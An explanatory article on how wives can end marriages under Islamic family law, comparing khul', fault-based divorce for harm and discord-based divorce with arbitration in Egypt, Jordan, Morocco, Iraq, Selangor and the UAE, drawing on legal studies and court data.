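# Helping women document harm for fault-based divorce under Islamic family law: evidence, khul' and the use of AI assistants

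## How a wife can end a marriage under Islamic family law

Islamic family law is the set of rules on marriage, divorce, maintenance and custody that Muslim jurists derived from the Qur'an and the example of the Prophet Muhammad. Most Muslim-majority states now apply these rules as statutes. A husband can end a marriage by his own declaration, but a wife generally needs either his agreement or a judge's decision. What she must prove and what she must give up depend on where she lives and which kind of divorce she asks for. To keep her financial rights, she usually has to prove in court that her husband harmed her.

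### The contract and the money in it

Marriage (*nikah*) is a contract that obliges the husband to pay his wife a dower, the *mahr*. Couples commonly divide it into a prompt part, due at marriage, and a deferred part, due at divorce or death. The amount can range from a single gold coin to a sum so large that governments have tried to cap it. *Women and Muslim Family Laws in Arab States* (Welchman 2007), a survey of Arab legislation up to the end of 2005, describes women using the mahr as protection, since a husband who still owes a large deferred part has a reason not to divorce lightly.

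The husband also owes maintenance during the marriage and, after a divorce, *'idda* maintenance through the waiting period (the *'idda*, usually about three months) before the wife may remarry. These sums matter more than they would in a system that splits a couple's assets, because under the traditional rules each spouse keeps what is in his or her own name. Welchman points out that the house and the business are more likely to be in the husband's name. Tunisia has let couples opt for joint property since 1998, and Morocco's 2004 code has judges weigh each spouse's work in building the family's wealth. Where no such rule exists, a wife without a salary may leave with little beyond her mahr and a few months of support.

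### Four ways out

*Talaq* is divorce pronounced by the husband. He needs no reason and, under the traditional rules, no court. After a first or second talaq, he can take his wife back during the waiting period. Legislators have set modest limits on this power. Under various Arab codes, a talaq has no effect if the husband was drunk, under duress or incoherent with rage, and three talaqs spoken at once count as a single revocable one. Tunisia went furthest and has allowed divorce only in court since 1956.

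A wife divorced by talaq keeps her deferred mahr and her 'idda maintenance, and in many countries she can also claim *mut'a*, compensation for a divorce she neither wanted nor caused. The classical jurists treated mut'a as a parting gift, which some required and others only recommended. Syria made it a statutory award in 1953, and every Arab code that Welchman surveyed had some version of it by 2005. In Egypt the minimum is two years' maintenance, with no ceiling. In one Egyptian case Welchman describes, a husband divorced his wife without reasonable cause after 33 years of marriage. The first court awarded her the minimum, and the appeal judges multiplied it by five.

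A husband can also delegate his power of talaq to his wife in the marriage contract, which in theory leaves her as free to end the marriage as he is. Few couples seem to do it. Some notaries told the anthropologist Ziba Mir-Hosseini in the early 1990s that they would never draw up a contract with such a clause, because it gave the marriage a shaky foundation.

Spouses can instead agree to divorce. The husband pronounces a talaq that is final at once, and the wife gives something up in return. In *mubara'a*, she renounces whatever he still owes her. In *khul'*, in the original sense of the word, she returns something she has already received, typically the prompt mahr. Neither spouse has to show fault, and the two families often settle the terms without a judge. Research that Welchman cites on Palestinian sharia court records from the 1960s to the 1990s found that a talaq in exchange for a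 general renunciation was the most common form of divorce. However, the records show what became legally enforceable, and the actual agreement may have included unrecorded payments in either direction. The disadvantage for the wife is that her husband can refuse to agree or hold out for more.

Judicial khul' removes the husband's veto. Egypt's Law No. 1 of 2000 allows a wife to petition for khul' without her husband's consent and without alleging fault. She declares that married life has become impossible, returns the mahr she has received and waives her remaining financial rights. The court tries to reconcile the couple and, if that fails, dissolves the marriage. Opponents challenged the law on the ground that all the Sunni schools had required the husband's agreement, but Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court dismissed their challenges at the end of 2002. Jordan copied the Egyptian rule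 in a temporary law of 2001, which the lower house of parliament twice refused to approve. Algeria added the words "without the husband's consent" to its code in 2005. The United Arab Emirates allowed judicial khul' the same year, but only against an obstinate husband, and Morocco declined to adopt judicial khul'.

Jurists have long disagreed about whether khul' requires the husband's consent. In a well-known report, the wife of Thabit ibn Qays told the Prophet that she found no fault in her husband's character or religion but could not go on living with him. The Prophet asked whether she would return the garden Thabit had given her as mahr. She said yes, and he told Thabit to take the garden and divorce her. Shah (2025), in *Validity of Faskh (Judicial Annulment) of Nikah (Islamic Marriage) due to Shiqaq*, interprets the Prophet as acting as a judge who heard her reason and did not make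 her stay. Jurists who require the husband's consent interpret the same story as a negotiated settlement.

That leaves fault-based judicial divorce, which different countries call *tatliq*, *tafriq* or *faskh*. The wife (in many codes, either spouse) asks a judge to end the marriage on a ground listed in the law. Common grounds are failure to pay maintenance, long absence, a prison sentence, serious illness, breach of a term in the marriage contract, and *darar* (harm of a kind the law accepts). She does not need her husband's consent, but she has to prove the ground. If she succeeds, she can keep her full financial rights. Many codes add a fallback for a wife who cannot prove harm but whose marriage is in lasting discord (*shiqaq*). Arbitrators try to reconcile the spouses and then report on who is to blame.

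### Why there is no single Islamic family law

The four Sunni schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, all condemn a husband who mistreats his wife, but they disagree about what a judge may do about it. According to a summary that Shah takes from a commentary on Jordanian law, the Hanafis, the Shafi'is and some Hanbalis let the judge reprimand the husband, order him to behave and send arbitrators, but the marriage ends only if the couple agree to a talaq or khul'. For the Malikis and other Hanbalis, once the wife has proved harm, the judge orders the husband to divorce her and pronounces the divorce himself if the husband refuses.

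Much of the argument concerns a verse of the Qur'an (4:35), which directs that a couple in discord should have one arbitrator from the husband's family and one from the wife's. Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, held that the arbitrators' decision binds the couple, whether it is to keep them together or to part them. His followers can point to a report that the caliph 'Uthman sent out two arbitrators with that choice. Opponents answer that the verse mentions only reconciliation, so arbitrators cannot separate a couple who have not authorised them to. Both sides can use the legal presumption that a state of affairs continues until something displaces it. The Maliki side applies it to marital harmony, which cruelty has ended, while the other side applies it to the marriage contract, which remains in force despite cruelty. Shah prefers the Maliki answer but accepts that a judge could validly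 rule either way.

A wife's options therefore depended heavily on which school the local courts followed. Under the Ottomans, they followed the Hanafi school. *Modernizing Muslim Family Law* (Abu-Odeh, 2004) uses majority Hanafi doctrine as its baseline for Egypt because it had the largest historical influence there. Under that doctrine, a wife whose husband was violent or had disappeared had very little basis for asking a judge to end the marriage.

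Twentieth-century reformers got around this by drawing on other legal opinions. The Ottoman Law of Family Rights of 1917, the first codification of Muslim family law in the Middle East, kept Hanafi opinion as its base but adopted minority views from within the school and rules from the others. Turkey soon replaced it with a version of the Swiss civil code, but parts of it still applied to Muslim Palestinians in Israel when Welchman wrote, and the codes of the newly independent Arab states in the 1950s drew on it. Egypt never applied the Ottoman law. Its own Law No. 25 of 1920 and Law No. 25 of 1929 let wives seek judicial divorce if their husbands failed to support them, deserted them or disappeared, and the 1929 law also introduced divorce for harm.

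*From pluralism to Hanafism and back*, a conference paper on nineteenth-century Egypt, disputes the usual account of these statutes as a step forward for women. For centuries, Egyptians could take a case to a judge from whichever school of law suited them, so a deserted wife could look for one who did not apply Hanafi doctrine. Procedural reforms in the nineteenth century removed that option by confining the sharia courts to Hanafi doctrine. The paper therefore treats the laws of the 1920s as a partial restoration of what women had lost less than a century earlier. The available summary covers legal options rather than how many women used them, but it is a useful warning against assuming that strict Hanafi law had always applied.

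British India solved the same problem the same way with the *Dissolution of Muslim Marriages Act, 1939*. Its drafters wrote that under Hanafi law a wife could not obtain a decree dissolving her marriage if her husband deserted or persistently maltreated her, and that this had caused "unspeakable misery to innumerable Muslim women". They added that Hanafi jurists allowed the use of another school's rules where their own caused hardship. Arafat (2015), in *The Dissolution Of Muslim Marriage Act, 1939 May Provide More Rights*, writes that the legislators also wanted to stop women from renouncing Islam to get out of their marriages, as some had been doing. India and Pakistan inherited the Act, and Pakistan's statute calls the relevant ground "cruelty".

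Borrowing the Maliki rule on harm is now close to universal, at least on paper. Shah compared the family codes of Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco, Qatar and Malaysia with a compendium by India's main Muslim personal law body. Although these texts start from all four schools, he found that they all rely on this rule. Because he worked from codes and commentaries, his comparison cannot show how readily judges in those countries grant the divorce.

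The codes also change. Egypt's courts work from laws of 1920 and 1929 and later statutes of 2000 and 2004, the newspaper Al-Shorouk reported in May 2026, after the Cabinet had sent parliament a 355-article bill on family matters. Under the bill, a wife seeking khul' would still return her mahr and waive rights, according to elbalad.news, and couples could record a wife's power to divorce herself in an annex to the marriage contract. The bill had not become law by 22 September 2026, when a member of the legislative committee told the newspaper Veto that the committee had not begun to discuss it.

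### The same marriage in four countries

Take a woman whose husband beats her at home. She has a hospital report, and nobody saw him do it.

In Egypt, a wife can sue for divorce on the grounds of harm, and if the judge believes her, she keeps her financial rights. *Divorced from Justice*, Human Rights Watch's 2004 report on the Egyptian system, found that women often needed an eyewitness to prove even physical abuse. A wife whose case looks too weak can file instead for khul', a divorce that doesn't require proof of harm but in which she gives up her financial rights and returns her dower.

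Under the law in force in Jordan in 2005, a wife who proved that her husband had beaten her was entitled only to arbitration, not to a divorce. The arbitrators had to attempt a reconciliation before they could recommend that the marriage end. Women's advocates in Jordan and Palestine criticised this rule. A newer Jordanian law, No. 15 of 2019, allows either spouse to seek separation for discord arising from physical or moral harm. According to Shah, the judge now gives the husband a month to improve his conduct, and the procedure gives weight to each spouse's share of the fault.

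According to Welchman, Kuwait had a rule much like Jordan's old one until 2004, when an amendment allowed the court to grant a divorce on proven injury without appointing arbitrators. Shah, writing two decades later, still describes Kuwaiti judges exhausting arbitration before they rule, so judges may skip arbitration less often than the amendment suggests.

In Morocco, evidence of harm such as a hospital report affects the financial settlement more than whether the wife gets a divorce. Since 2004, either spouse has been able to petition for divorce on the ground of discord, and the court must rule within six months. If reconciliation fails, the court grants the divorce, then assesses each spouse's responsibility to decide the settlement.

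### Proving what happens at home

Outside a system like Morocco's, a wife who wants both the divorce and her money must prove what happened in private. Welchman observes that without a hospital report or a criminal conviction for assault, problems of proof and the attitudes of judges may block the claim altogether. The process can also take years. When Egypt's National Council for Women explained the khul' law to a United Nations committee in 2000, it said that the average divorce case before the reform had taken five to seven years and that some had ended in refusal. The Council was promoting the new law and had reason to present the old procedure unfavourably, but the interviews that Human Rights Watch gathered a few years later are consistent with its account.

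In most Arab codes, a wife who stays married but moves somewhere safer can lose her maintenance if the court rules her "disobedient" (*nashiz*) for leaving the marital home without a reason it accepts. Violence is usually an accepted reason, but she still has to prove it.

Many women give up the money instead. A 40-year-old woman married to an abusive alcoholic told Human Rights Watch that she chose khul' although she knew a fault-based divorce could have brought her everything she was owed. She said that a fault-based divorce took too long and that she expected to get nothing in the end. Yefet (2011), in *Lifting the Egyptian Veil*, calls a wife's way out of marriage in Egypt "almost entirely blocked". That is too strong, since Egypt had allowed khul' for a decade by then, but it is much closer to the truth for a woman who cannot afford to return her mahr and live without support.

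A woman seeking a divorce has to choose a route before she files anything, and the choice depends on rules that differ between countries and on a guess about what a judge will accept as proof. The people she might ask are not always safe or sympathetic. Human Rights Watch found that male officials controlled nearly every step of an Egyptian divorce, and her relatives may want the marriage to last. She might instead ask an AI assistant, a general-purpose chatbot built on a large language model, because it replies at once and has no connection to her family, though its reply may be inaccurate. Human Rights Watch's interviews in Egypt predate such assistants by almost two decades, so they are evidence of what women needed to find out, but not of where they look for it now.

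## What counts as harm

Under Article 6 of Egypt's Law No. 25 of 1929, a wife can ask a judge for a divorce if her husband has harmed her in a way that makes it impossible for people of the couple's standing to go on living together. The law does not list acts that count as harm, so the judge decides whether the husband's conduct meets this test. The judge considers what people like this wife and her husband could tolerate, as well as what she herself can bear.

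The Arabic word *darar* (harm) is very broad. It means the opposite of benefit, and jurists base their rules on a saying of the Prophet that there should be neither harm nor the return of harm. Trigiyatno and Sutrisno (2022), in *Dharar as a Reason for Divorce Lawsuit in Fiqh and Legislation*, cite the modern jurist Wahba al-Zuhayli, whose definition covers anything a husband does or says to hurt his wife. His examples include vile insults, severe beating, forcing her to do what God forbids, and shunning her without good reason. Other jurists also count misfortunes the husband never chose, such as poverty or a disability that began after the wedding. Legislators have had to narrow the definition, and have done so in different ways.

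### Formulas and lists

Iraq's legislators did not define harm either. Alshekh (2026), in *Regulations of Dissolution for Harm in Islamic Jurisprudence and Comparative Law*, compares Iraq's Personal Status Law No. 188 of 1959 with the 2003 family law of Selangor (each Malaysian state makes its own family law for Muslims). He reports that Iraq's Federal Court of Cassation has supplied a definition much like Egypt's, but without the reference to standing. Under this definition, harm is any act or conduct by which one spouse hurts the other, materially or morally, so that married life cannot continue. He cites a Cairo textbook on civil law for the definition, not a ruling, so the exact wording is less certain than the general approach.

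Article 40 of the Iraqi law also names particular grounds, including infidelity, marriage before the age of 18 without a judge's consent, a husband's second marriage without the court's permission, addiction, and gambling in the marital home. Alshekh calls the list closed in one passage and a set of examples in another, a difference that matters to a wife whose complaint is not on it. He also objects to limiting the gambling ground to the marital home, since a husband who loses the family's money elsewhere does the same damage. Article 40 no longer governs every Muslim marriage in Iraq, because a 2025 amendment lets couples choose a separate Shi'i (Ja'fari) code. Trigiyatno and Sutrisno group the classical Ja'fari school with the Hanafis, who did not let a wife obtain a divorce for mistreatment. A wife therefore first needs to know which code applies to her.

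Selangor's legislators wrote a definition and a long list. Section 2 defines harm as injury to a wife's religion, person, mind, property or honour. Section 53 then sets out when a spouse can seek *fasakh*, a judicial dissolution. Some of the grounds are periods that a court can check against a calendar:

- the husband has been absent, or nobody has known where he is, for more than a year
- he has failed to maintain his wife for three months
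- a court has sentenced him to three years or more in prison
- he has wilfully refused marital relations for four months

Other grounds depend on the kind of conduct. A wife can complain that her husband habitually hurts her, keeps disreputable company, tries to force her into immoral conduct, wastes her property, obstructs her religious practice or treats his wives unequally. This list closely follows the definition of cruelty in British India's 1939 Act, which also includes habitual assault.

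Alshekh concludes that Selangor's law is more detailed and covers more kinds of harm, while Iraq's gives the judge more freedom. This is a fair reading of the texts, but his reference list includes only one court decision, an Iraqi one from 2008, so the comparison cannot show whether a wife with the same case would do better in Selangor or Iraq.

Trigiyatno and Sutrisno compared the laws of Indonesia, Bahrain, Sudan, Qatar and Morocco, which they chose to represent different schools of Islamic law. In all five countries, a wife can seek divorce for physical or psychological harm but must prove it. Only Indonesia's law emphasizes cruelty and physical abuse. They consider Morocco's code the most complete because it treats a breach of the marriage contract as harm and provides for compensation, which the other four laws do not discuss. Saudi Arabia's Personal Status Law of 2022 sets a general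 standard, under which the court dissolves the marriage if the wife proves harm that makes it impossible for the couple to live together on decent terms. Jordan's 2019 law instead treats harm as a cause of discord.

A general definition of harm can cover new kinds of mistreatment, but a wife can't be sure what a court will accept. According to Egyptian Streets' *Should Egyptian Women Be Allowed to Divorce Addicted or Mentally Ill Husbands?* (2026), Egyptian law does not clearly name a husband's addiction or serious mental illness as a ground, so wives plead general harm or choose khul'. In April 2026 a member of parliament, Amira Fouad, proposed making both conditions explicit grounds, which a wife would prove with medical reports, psychiatric evaluations and drug tests. Iraq already lists addiction as a ground, but the wife needs a report from an official medical committee. With a specific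 ground, she does not have to argue that addiction is harmful enough, but she still has to get her husband examined.

### How serious, how often, and whether he meant it

Every school of law that allows divorce for harm excludes ordinary quarrels, but jurists set the threshold differently. In Alshekh's account, Maliki jurists accept any act that damages a wife's dignity, religion or physical safety, and many of them accept distress beyond the ordinary even if no single act is extreme. Hanbali jurists look at whether the husband has persistently deprived her of maintenance, housing or decent treatment. Shafi'i jurists, who are much less willing to grant a divorce, require visible, provable harm.

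In Egypt and Iraq, a wife who proves that her husband hit her may still, on paper, have to show that he went beyond what the law tolerates. Egypt's Court of Cassation has defined harm as material or moral hurt that exceeds the "discipline" (*ta'dib*) the law permits a husband. *Inscribing Islamic Shari‘a in Egyptian Divorce Law* (Lindbekk 2017), a study of divorce cases in Cairo's family courts, reports that the judges relied on a verse of the Qur'an (4:34) that mentions admonishing a disobedient wife, then refusing to share her bed, then beating her. They called beating detestable but permissible, allowed it only in extreme necessity, and left the trial judge to assess its severity. Alshekh describes a similar exception for lawful discipline in Iraq.

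Most jurists also require the harm to be repeated. They reason that a husband should have a warning and a chance to change, and that only repetition shows settled behaviour rather than a lapse. Some Malikis make an exception for a single grave act, such as a severe beating or an outrageous insult. They see the rule as meant to protect the wife, so she should not have to suffer a second beating before she qualifies for a divorce.

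Alshekh lists malice as a test of harm, but the husband's intent matters mainly when he does something he is otherwise entitled to do. The Qur'an (2:231) forbids a man to hold on to his wife in order to hurt her, and jurists inferred that a legal right loses its protection when he uses it out of spite. For many other grounds, his intent is irrelevant. A husband who goes to prison for three years probably did not do it to harm his wife, yet in Selangor she can seek a dissolution. Intent can also help his defence, because the Maliki examples that Trigiyatno and Sutrisno collect include blows "not meant to educate", and a husband could answer that he was correcting her.

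Psychological harm falls within what most of these laws call moral harm (*darar ma'nawi*), as opposed to material harm. Maliki jurists counted insults, humiliation and bad company in marriage as harm centuries ago. A judge looks at what the husband said or did and whether the marriage can survive it, so a wife does not need a psychiatric diagnosis to have a claim, and a diagnosis alone would not show that her husband was the cause. These laws treat separately some kinds of conduct that a psychologist might group together as controlling behaviour. Selangor's list, for example, has separate entries for a wife's property, her religious practice and her treatment alongside other wives.

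Alshekh argues that what counts as harm changes with custom, and that acts people once did not speak of may now amount to serious psychological harm. He wants Iraq's legislators to define such harm explicitly and its courts to admit more psychological and social reports. Until they do, much depends on what each judge considers normal in a marriage.

### Harm for whom?

Egypt's Court of Cassation has repeatedly held that the test of harm is subjective. According to Lindbekk, the judges meant that what counts as harm may vary with the spouses' background, circumstances, education, culture and social milieu. The word "subjective" is confusing here because the test depends on what a judge believes is intolerable for a woman like the wife, not on how much she herself suffered. Alshekh finds the same idea among the classical jurists. A coarse word might be grave harm to a woman from a learned or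 sheltered family but might not count as harm to another woman.

One objection is that if a judge believes husbands in poor districts commonly hit their wives, a poor woman has to endure more than a rich one before she can get the same divorce. The historian Amira Sonbol observed that Egyptian judges in the 1990s readily accepted violence against poor women.

Lindbekk, by contrast, found that a couple's class made no difference to how judges treated beating in rulings from 2008 to 2013. She studied one family court in an upper-middle-class part of Cairo, four in poorer areas, and a random sample of decisions from the Cairo Appeal Court, and she interviewed 20 judges. In every area, judges generally granted the divorce if an eyewitness had seen the beating. Appeal judges tended to treat beating as incompatible with the mercy and affection on which the Qur'an bases marriage. On that reasoning,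 a husband's supposed right to discipline his wife does not justify beating her, whatever her social background.

Her explanation is that judges had little time to consider anyone's background, so they checked whether the wife met a few narrow criteria and granted the divorce if she did. The panels she observed handled 50 to 100 cases a week, and judges wrote their decisions from computer templates (two presiding judges told her they had developed 18, either each or between them). Judges could be openly condescending to poorer people in hearings, but less of this appeared in the written judgments.

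This answers Sonbol's objection only for beatings that somebody saw. Lindbekk reports a general practice without giving success rates, and the courts she studied were all in Cairo. Judges were also still willing to condone a beating when trying to reconcile a couple. The class standard could do the most damage in cases of verbal abuse, because a judge applying it could decide that a poorer woman is used to being spoken to that way. The finding about beatings doesn't cover those cases.

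### "Merely a familial disagreement"

A case from the United Arab Emirates shows how far two courts can differ over the same facts. *The Assessment Of Whether Harm Was Caused In A Marriage To Justify* (Elhais, 2026) summarises Cassation Appeal No. 223 of 2023, in which the husband sought the divorce. The couple were non-Muslims and had been married for four years. He accused his wife of physical and mental cruelty, of filing false cases against him in India, and of being rude to his mother. She denied it all, accused him of assaulting her, and said she wanted to reconcile.

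The first court granted the divorce under Article 117 of the 2005 Personal Status Law, which let either spouse seek one for harm that made the marriage impossible to continue. It accepted that the wife had brought false criminal cases and that witnesses had confirmed her disrespect. The appeal court reversed the decision under Article 122, which required lawful evidence and judgments against one of the spouses. It considered the dispute "merely a familial disagreement" and thought the husband's witnesses had proved only that his wife and his mother did not get along. The Court of Cassation let the reversal stand, holding that lower courts decide whether harm has occurred, as long as their reasoning is sound and based on the documents.

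The principle would apply equally to a wife. If the lower courts decide that what she endured was ordinary family conflict, the highest court is unlikely to weigh the facts again. One case cannot show whether wives and husbands are treated the same in practice.

The articles cited in the judgment are also out of date, although Elhais published his summary in May 2026. According to *Family Law 2026* (Al Khouri and Elhais, 2026), Federal Decree-Law No. 41 of 2024 now governs Muslims in the UAE, while non-Muslims come under a 2022 decree-law or, in Abu Dhabi, a 2021 law on civil marriage. The 2024 law took effect on 15 April 2025. Horizlaw's *Key Amendments and Legal Implications of Federal Decree-Law No. 41 of 2024* reports that judges no longer have to follow a particular school of law and can interpret the sharia in light of the public interest. Under Article 72, a judge who finds the harm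 unproven dismisses the claim, and the article also governs when the spouse may file again. The legal directory Chambers adds that Article 80 makes addiction to intoxicants a ground for either spouse to seek divorce. Judges still have the discretion that decided the 2023 case.

### Five hard cases

In the Cairo courts that Lindbekk studied, a single severe beating would generally have been enough to establish harm if a witness had seen it. In Iraq, severe beating is a standard example of serious harm, and Alshekh mentions a decision that treated a wife's grave injuries as proof. In Selangor, the word "habitually" (*lazim* in the Malay text) excludes isolated acts, so a wife who was severely beaten once would need to show earlier incidents or persuade the judge that a single attack meets the general definition in section 2, which does not mention repetition.

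A wife who has endured years of insults without violence faces the opposite difficulty, because she can easily allege that the harm was repeated but will struggle to establish that it was serious. The laws of Egypt, Iraq and Selangor all recognise moral harm, and so do the five that Trigiyatno and Sutrisno compared, though Indonesia's emphasis on physical abuse makes it the least promising of them. She would have to show what her husband said, how often, and why it went beyond the bickering that judges expect in any marriage. In Egypt, the court would also judge the harm by the standard of people like her. Even witnesses may not be enough, since the husband in the UAE case had witnesses to the disrespect and still lost.

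A second marriage is not harm in itself under most of these laws. Iraq comes closest, because judges there presume harm if the husband marries again without the court's permission, and the first wife has to prove only that he did so. In Selangor, her complaint would be that he treats his wives unequally. In Morocco, she could rely on a term in her marriage contract that he had broken. Egypt amended its 1929 law in 1985 to let a first wife seek divorce within a year of learning about the new marriage, but she has to show that it caused her material or moral harm. Under the pending Egyptian bill, elbalad.news reports, a couple could agree in an annex to their contract that he will not marry again without her written permission, and she could seek a divorce if she refused permission.

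A husband's refusal to support his wife is usually the simplest of the five to establish, because many laws make it a separate ground for divorce with a fixed period. In Selangor, the period is three months. In the UAE, according to the law firm LY Lawyers, Article 77 of the 2024 law lets a wife seek divorce after 30 days without maintenance, which includes food, clothing, housing and medical treatment. She has to show that he owed the money and did not pay, but not that he meant to hurt her. In Iraq, a judge can also treat non-payment as circumstantial evidence of harm more generally.

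The definitions of harm are least adequate for sexual coercion. Classical Maliki works list anal intercourse as harm, and Selangor's law covers a husband who tries to force his wife into immoral conduct. In 2008, Iraq's Federal Court of Cassation held that forced sodomy is grave harm that justifies divorce, and Alshekh describes a ruling that relied on a medical report of its effects. All of these involve acts that Islamic law forbids even if the wife consents. A woman whose husband forces her to have ordinary intercourse has no equally clear rule to rely on, and the Iraqi ruling does not settle whether force alone would have been enough. She would have to present it as part of a wider pattern of injury or degradation and persuade the judge to see it that way.

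## Discord as a separate ground, and the arbitrators

A wife who cannot prove that her husband harmed her may still be able to show that the marriage has broken down. Many family codes let a judge dissolve a marriage for *shiqaq*, serious and lasting discord between the spouses. To find harm, a judge has to establish what one spouse did to the other, but the judge can be sure that discord exists without knowing who caused it. This matters most when abuse happens in private, because neighbours and relatives who never saw any violence can often still tell that the marriage has broken down.

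The Arabic word for discord comes from a root meaning "side", because each spouse has taken a different side. In *Judicial Verification of the Wife's Claim in a Case of Separation*, a study of Jordanian law, Arabyat and Shammout (2025) found no clear definition among the early jurists, but they quote a description by al-Shafi'i, the founder of the Shafi'i school. In his description, each spouse accuses the other of withholding what is due, neither offers anything the other would accept, and they neither separate nor settle the quarrel.

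### The verse and its two arbitrators

The procedure for discord goes back to Qur'an 4:35, which calls for one arbitrator from each spouse's family. Jurists have long disagreed about whether these arbitrators can separate a couple, as Malik held, or only reconcile them. This matters to a wife seeking divorce because, if arbitrators can only reconcile, her husband can stay married by refusing every proposal. The Ottoman Law of Family Rights of 1917 made discord a ground for arbitration that could end in separation. Modern codes such as Morocco's avoid much of the disagreement by leaving the divorce to the court, so the arbitrators mainly attempt a settlement and help the judge understand the quarrel.

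Most of these codes borrow from Maliki manuals, which treat arbitration as a way of dealing with uncertainty about fault. In the commentary that Arabyat and Shammout quote, a wife whose witnesses establish the harm can have her divorce without arbitration, and on the prevailing view a single proven incident is enough. The judge sends arbitrators only if each spouse blames the other, neither has proof, and he cannot tell which of them is at fault.

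### From the first complaint to the arbitrators' report

Jordan's legislators put more stages between the complaint and the divorce. Under Article 126 of the 2019 law and the rules of sharia court procedure, as Arabyat and Shammout describe them, a wife's claim goes through these steps:

1. The court refers the couple to a family reconciliation office, which may persuade her to drop the claim, draw up an agreement or report that it has failed. Jordan's High Sharia Court held in 2021 that omitting this referral makes the proceedings void.
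2. The judge tries to reconcile the couple in court.
3. If they remain at odds, the judge warns the husband to mend his conduct and adjourns the case for at least a month.
4. If the discord continues and the wife persists, the judge appoints two arbitrators, one from each family where possible. Otherwise he chooses two people with experience, a reputation for fairness and the ability to reconcile a couple.
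5. The arbitrators examine the dispute and try once more to settle it.

In several other countries, the court sends arbitrators only after a claim of harm has failed or the wife has brought it again. Repeated complaints also matter in the Maliki texts, because they give a judge reason to believe that something is wrong between the couple even if nobody can prove what. Arabyat and Shammout apply this to a spouse's complaints to the police or a family protection unit. Repeated complaints of this kind can justify sending arbitrators, so a complaint that had no result at the time may still help a wife later.

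Jordan sets a minimum period of one month, which guards against a hasty divorce, while Morocco sets a maximum of six months from the petition so that a husband can't drag the case out.

The judge's freedom to depart from the arbitrators' findings also varies. According to *Divorce Reform in Egypt and Morocco* (Sonneveld, 2019), Moroccan courts grant the divorce once the arbitrators have failed to reconcile the couple. Egypt's rule dates from a 1979 reform, which parliament replaced with Law No. 100 of 1985. Under Article 11 of the 1985 law, a wife can obtain a divorce for discord even if the arbitrators conclude that she is more to blame than her husband, though their finding may affect her finances. She must persist in her claim and persuade the judge that married life has become impossible.

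### What a share of the blame costs

In a Maliki formula for recording such cases, the arbitrators decide how much of the deferred mahr to cancel according to who is at fault. Arabyat and Shammout take the formula from al-Mawwaq, a fifteenth-century jurist. The couple have complained repeatedly, neither has any proof, both have refused a settlement, and the judge has sent two arbitrators. If the arbitrators find that each spouse has wronged the other, they cancel half of the deferred mahr. If they find the wife alone at fault, they cancel all of it. If they find the husband at fault, they separate the couple with a final divorce, and the formula lists no deduction.

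Suppose the husband still owes a deferred mahr of 10,000. The wife would receive 10,000 if the arbitrators blame him, 5,000 if they blame both spouses, and nothing if they blame her. Blaming both is an easy compromise for two relatives who will have to keep seeing each other, and here it would cost her 5,000. She doesn't need to prove harm to divorce on the ground of discord, but her evidence of his conduct still affects how much she receives.

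Moroccan judges don't use such fixed fractions when they assess each spouse's responsibility under Article 97 of the 2004 code. A wife who files for discord can keep her deferred mahr and 'idda maintenance, so she does much better than an Egyptian wife who files for khul'. But she loses mut'a, because the Court of Cassation in Rabat ruled in September 2010 that a wife can receive it only if the husband started the divorce. If she blames him for the breakdown, she has to claim compensation separately, and he can claim it from her in the same way.

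How often wives pay is unclear. The judges and lawyers Sonneveld interviewed said it rarely happens, because the husband has to ask for the money and prove that his wife contributed to the discord. Two other scholars she cites suggest that judges often award compensation to husbands who demand it, but give no figures either.

### Morocco, where discord became the usual route

Discord was a much weaker ground for divorce in Morocco before 2004, because a wife who relied on it had to prove that it had caused her harm. The new code dropped that requirement and opened the procedure to husbands. According to Sonneveld, they need only state in court that there is discord.

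Moroccan women quickly turned to divorce for discord. In the late 1980s, fault-based divorces made up less than 3 percent of divorce requests at two courts in Rabat and Salé. In 2011, Moroccan courts settled 32,365 discord cases, and wives had filed 68 percent of those registered that year. From these official figures, Sonneveld estimates that 22,008 wives obtained a divorce for discord, while about 7,000 started a divorce by mutual agreement. There were also 4,147 divorces by khul' and 563 for the husband's absence. Discord accounted for roughly two-thirds of the divorces women started.

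Her visits to nine courts suggest that khul' then declined further. Of more than 2,000 requests women made there in May 2014, two were for khul', and a clerk in the Fes-Boulemane region told her he had not registered one in two years. All these figures come from the reform's first ten years, and the balance may have shifted since.

If wives filed 68 percent of the cases, they filed about twice as many as husbands did, so Sonneveld overstates her figures when she writes that men use the procedure almost as often as women. Still, a third of the cases is a striking share, given that a Moroccan husband already had talaq. Money may partly explain it. A husband who wants a talaq has to deposit what he owes his wife and children with the court within 30 days of failed mediation, and if he doesn't, the court treats him as having changed his mind. At first, a husband who filed for discord faced no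 such deadline, although the practice changed a few years later. Who files also matters to the wife, because under the 2010 ruling she can still receive mut'a if her husband files.

Most of the women Sonneveld spoke to had reasons that would have supported a fault-based claim, usually that their husbands did not maintain them. They chose discord because it was faster. Even after winning, a wife has to collect the deferred mahr herself, which judges admitted to Sonneveld can be hard. Sonneveld interviewed the husband of one woman who had a good job and was ready to give up everything except custody of the children. Sonneveld expects that poorer women may also abandon their claims rather than spend months pursuing them, but she did not establish how many do.

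### Verification in Jordan

Jordan's legislators kept the requirement of harm but relaxed how a wife establishes it. Under Article 126, a spouse who seeks separation for discord must allege harm that makes it impossible to continue married life, which can include persistent neglect of marital duties. A husband who brings the claim must prove the harm, whereas the judge must "verify" the claim if the wife brings it.

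Arabyat and Shammout attribute the difference to changes in the statute. The 1951 family law let the judge act once he was satisfied, by whatever means he chose, that there was discord. The 1976 law required the wife to have "proved" that her husband harmed her. Judges understood this as full legal proof, so they applied the ordinary rule that whoever makes a claim must bring the evidence for it. The current law uses "verified" instead, which Arabyat and Shammout interpret as a return to the freedom of 1951.

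Jordan's sharia appeal court has defined verification as the judge's use of evidence, indications or circumstances that convince him entrenched discord exists. The judge starts by listening to the couple. If the husband admits the discord, the matter is settled. If the husband denies it, the judge can look at written records, draw inferences from earlier complaints, hear people who know the marriage only by reputation, and order further inquiries. His reasons must still follow from the material before him, and a first impression is not enough.

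Morocco's law goes further, since a Moroccan court does not need to find harm at all, whereas a Jordanian judge must still be convinced of it. In a 2021 decision that the study cites, the High Sharia Court held that harm must be proven if the husband denies it, but that repeated court complaints by each spouse against the other can prove it. That comes close to treating the quarrel itself as evidence of harm. The study is inconsistent about how harm and discord are related, describing harm first as the cause of discord and a few lines later as its result.

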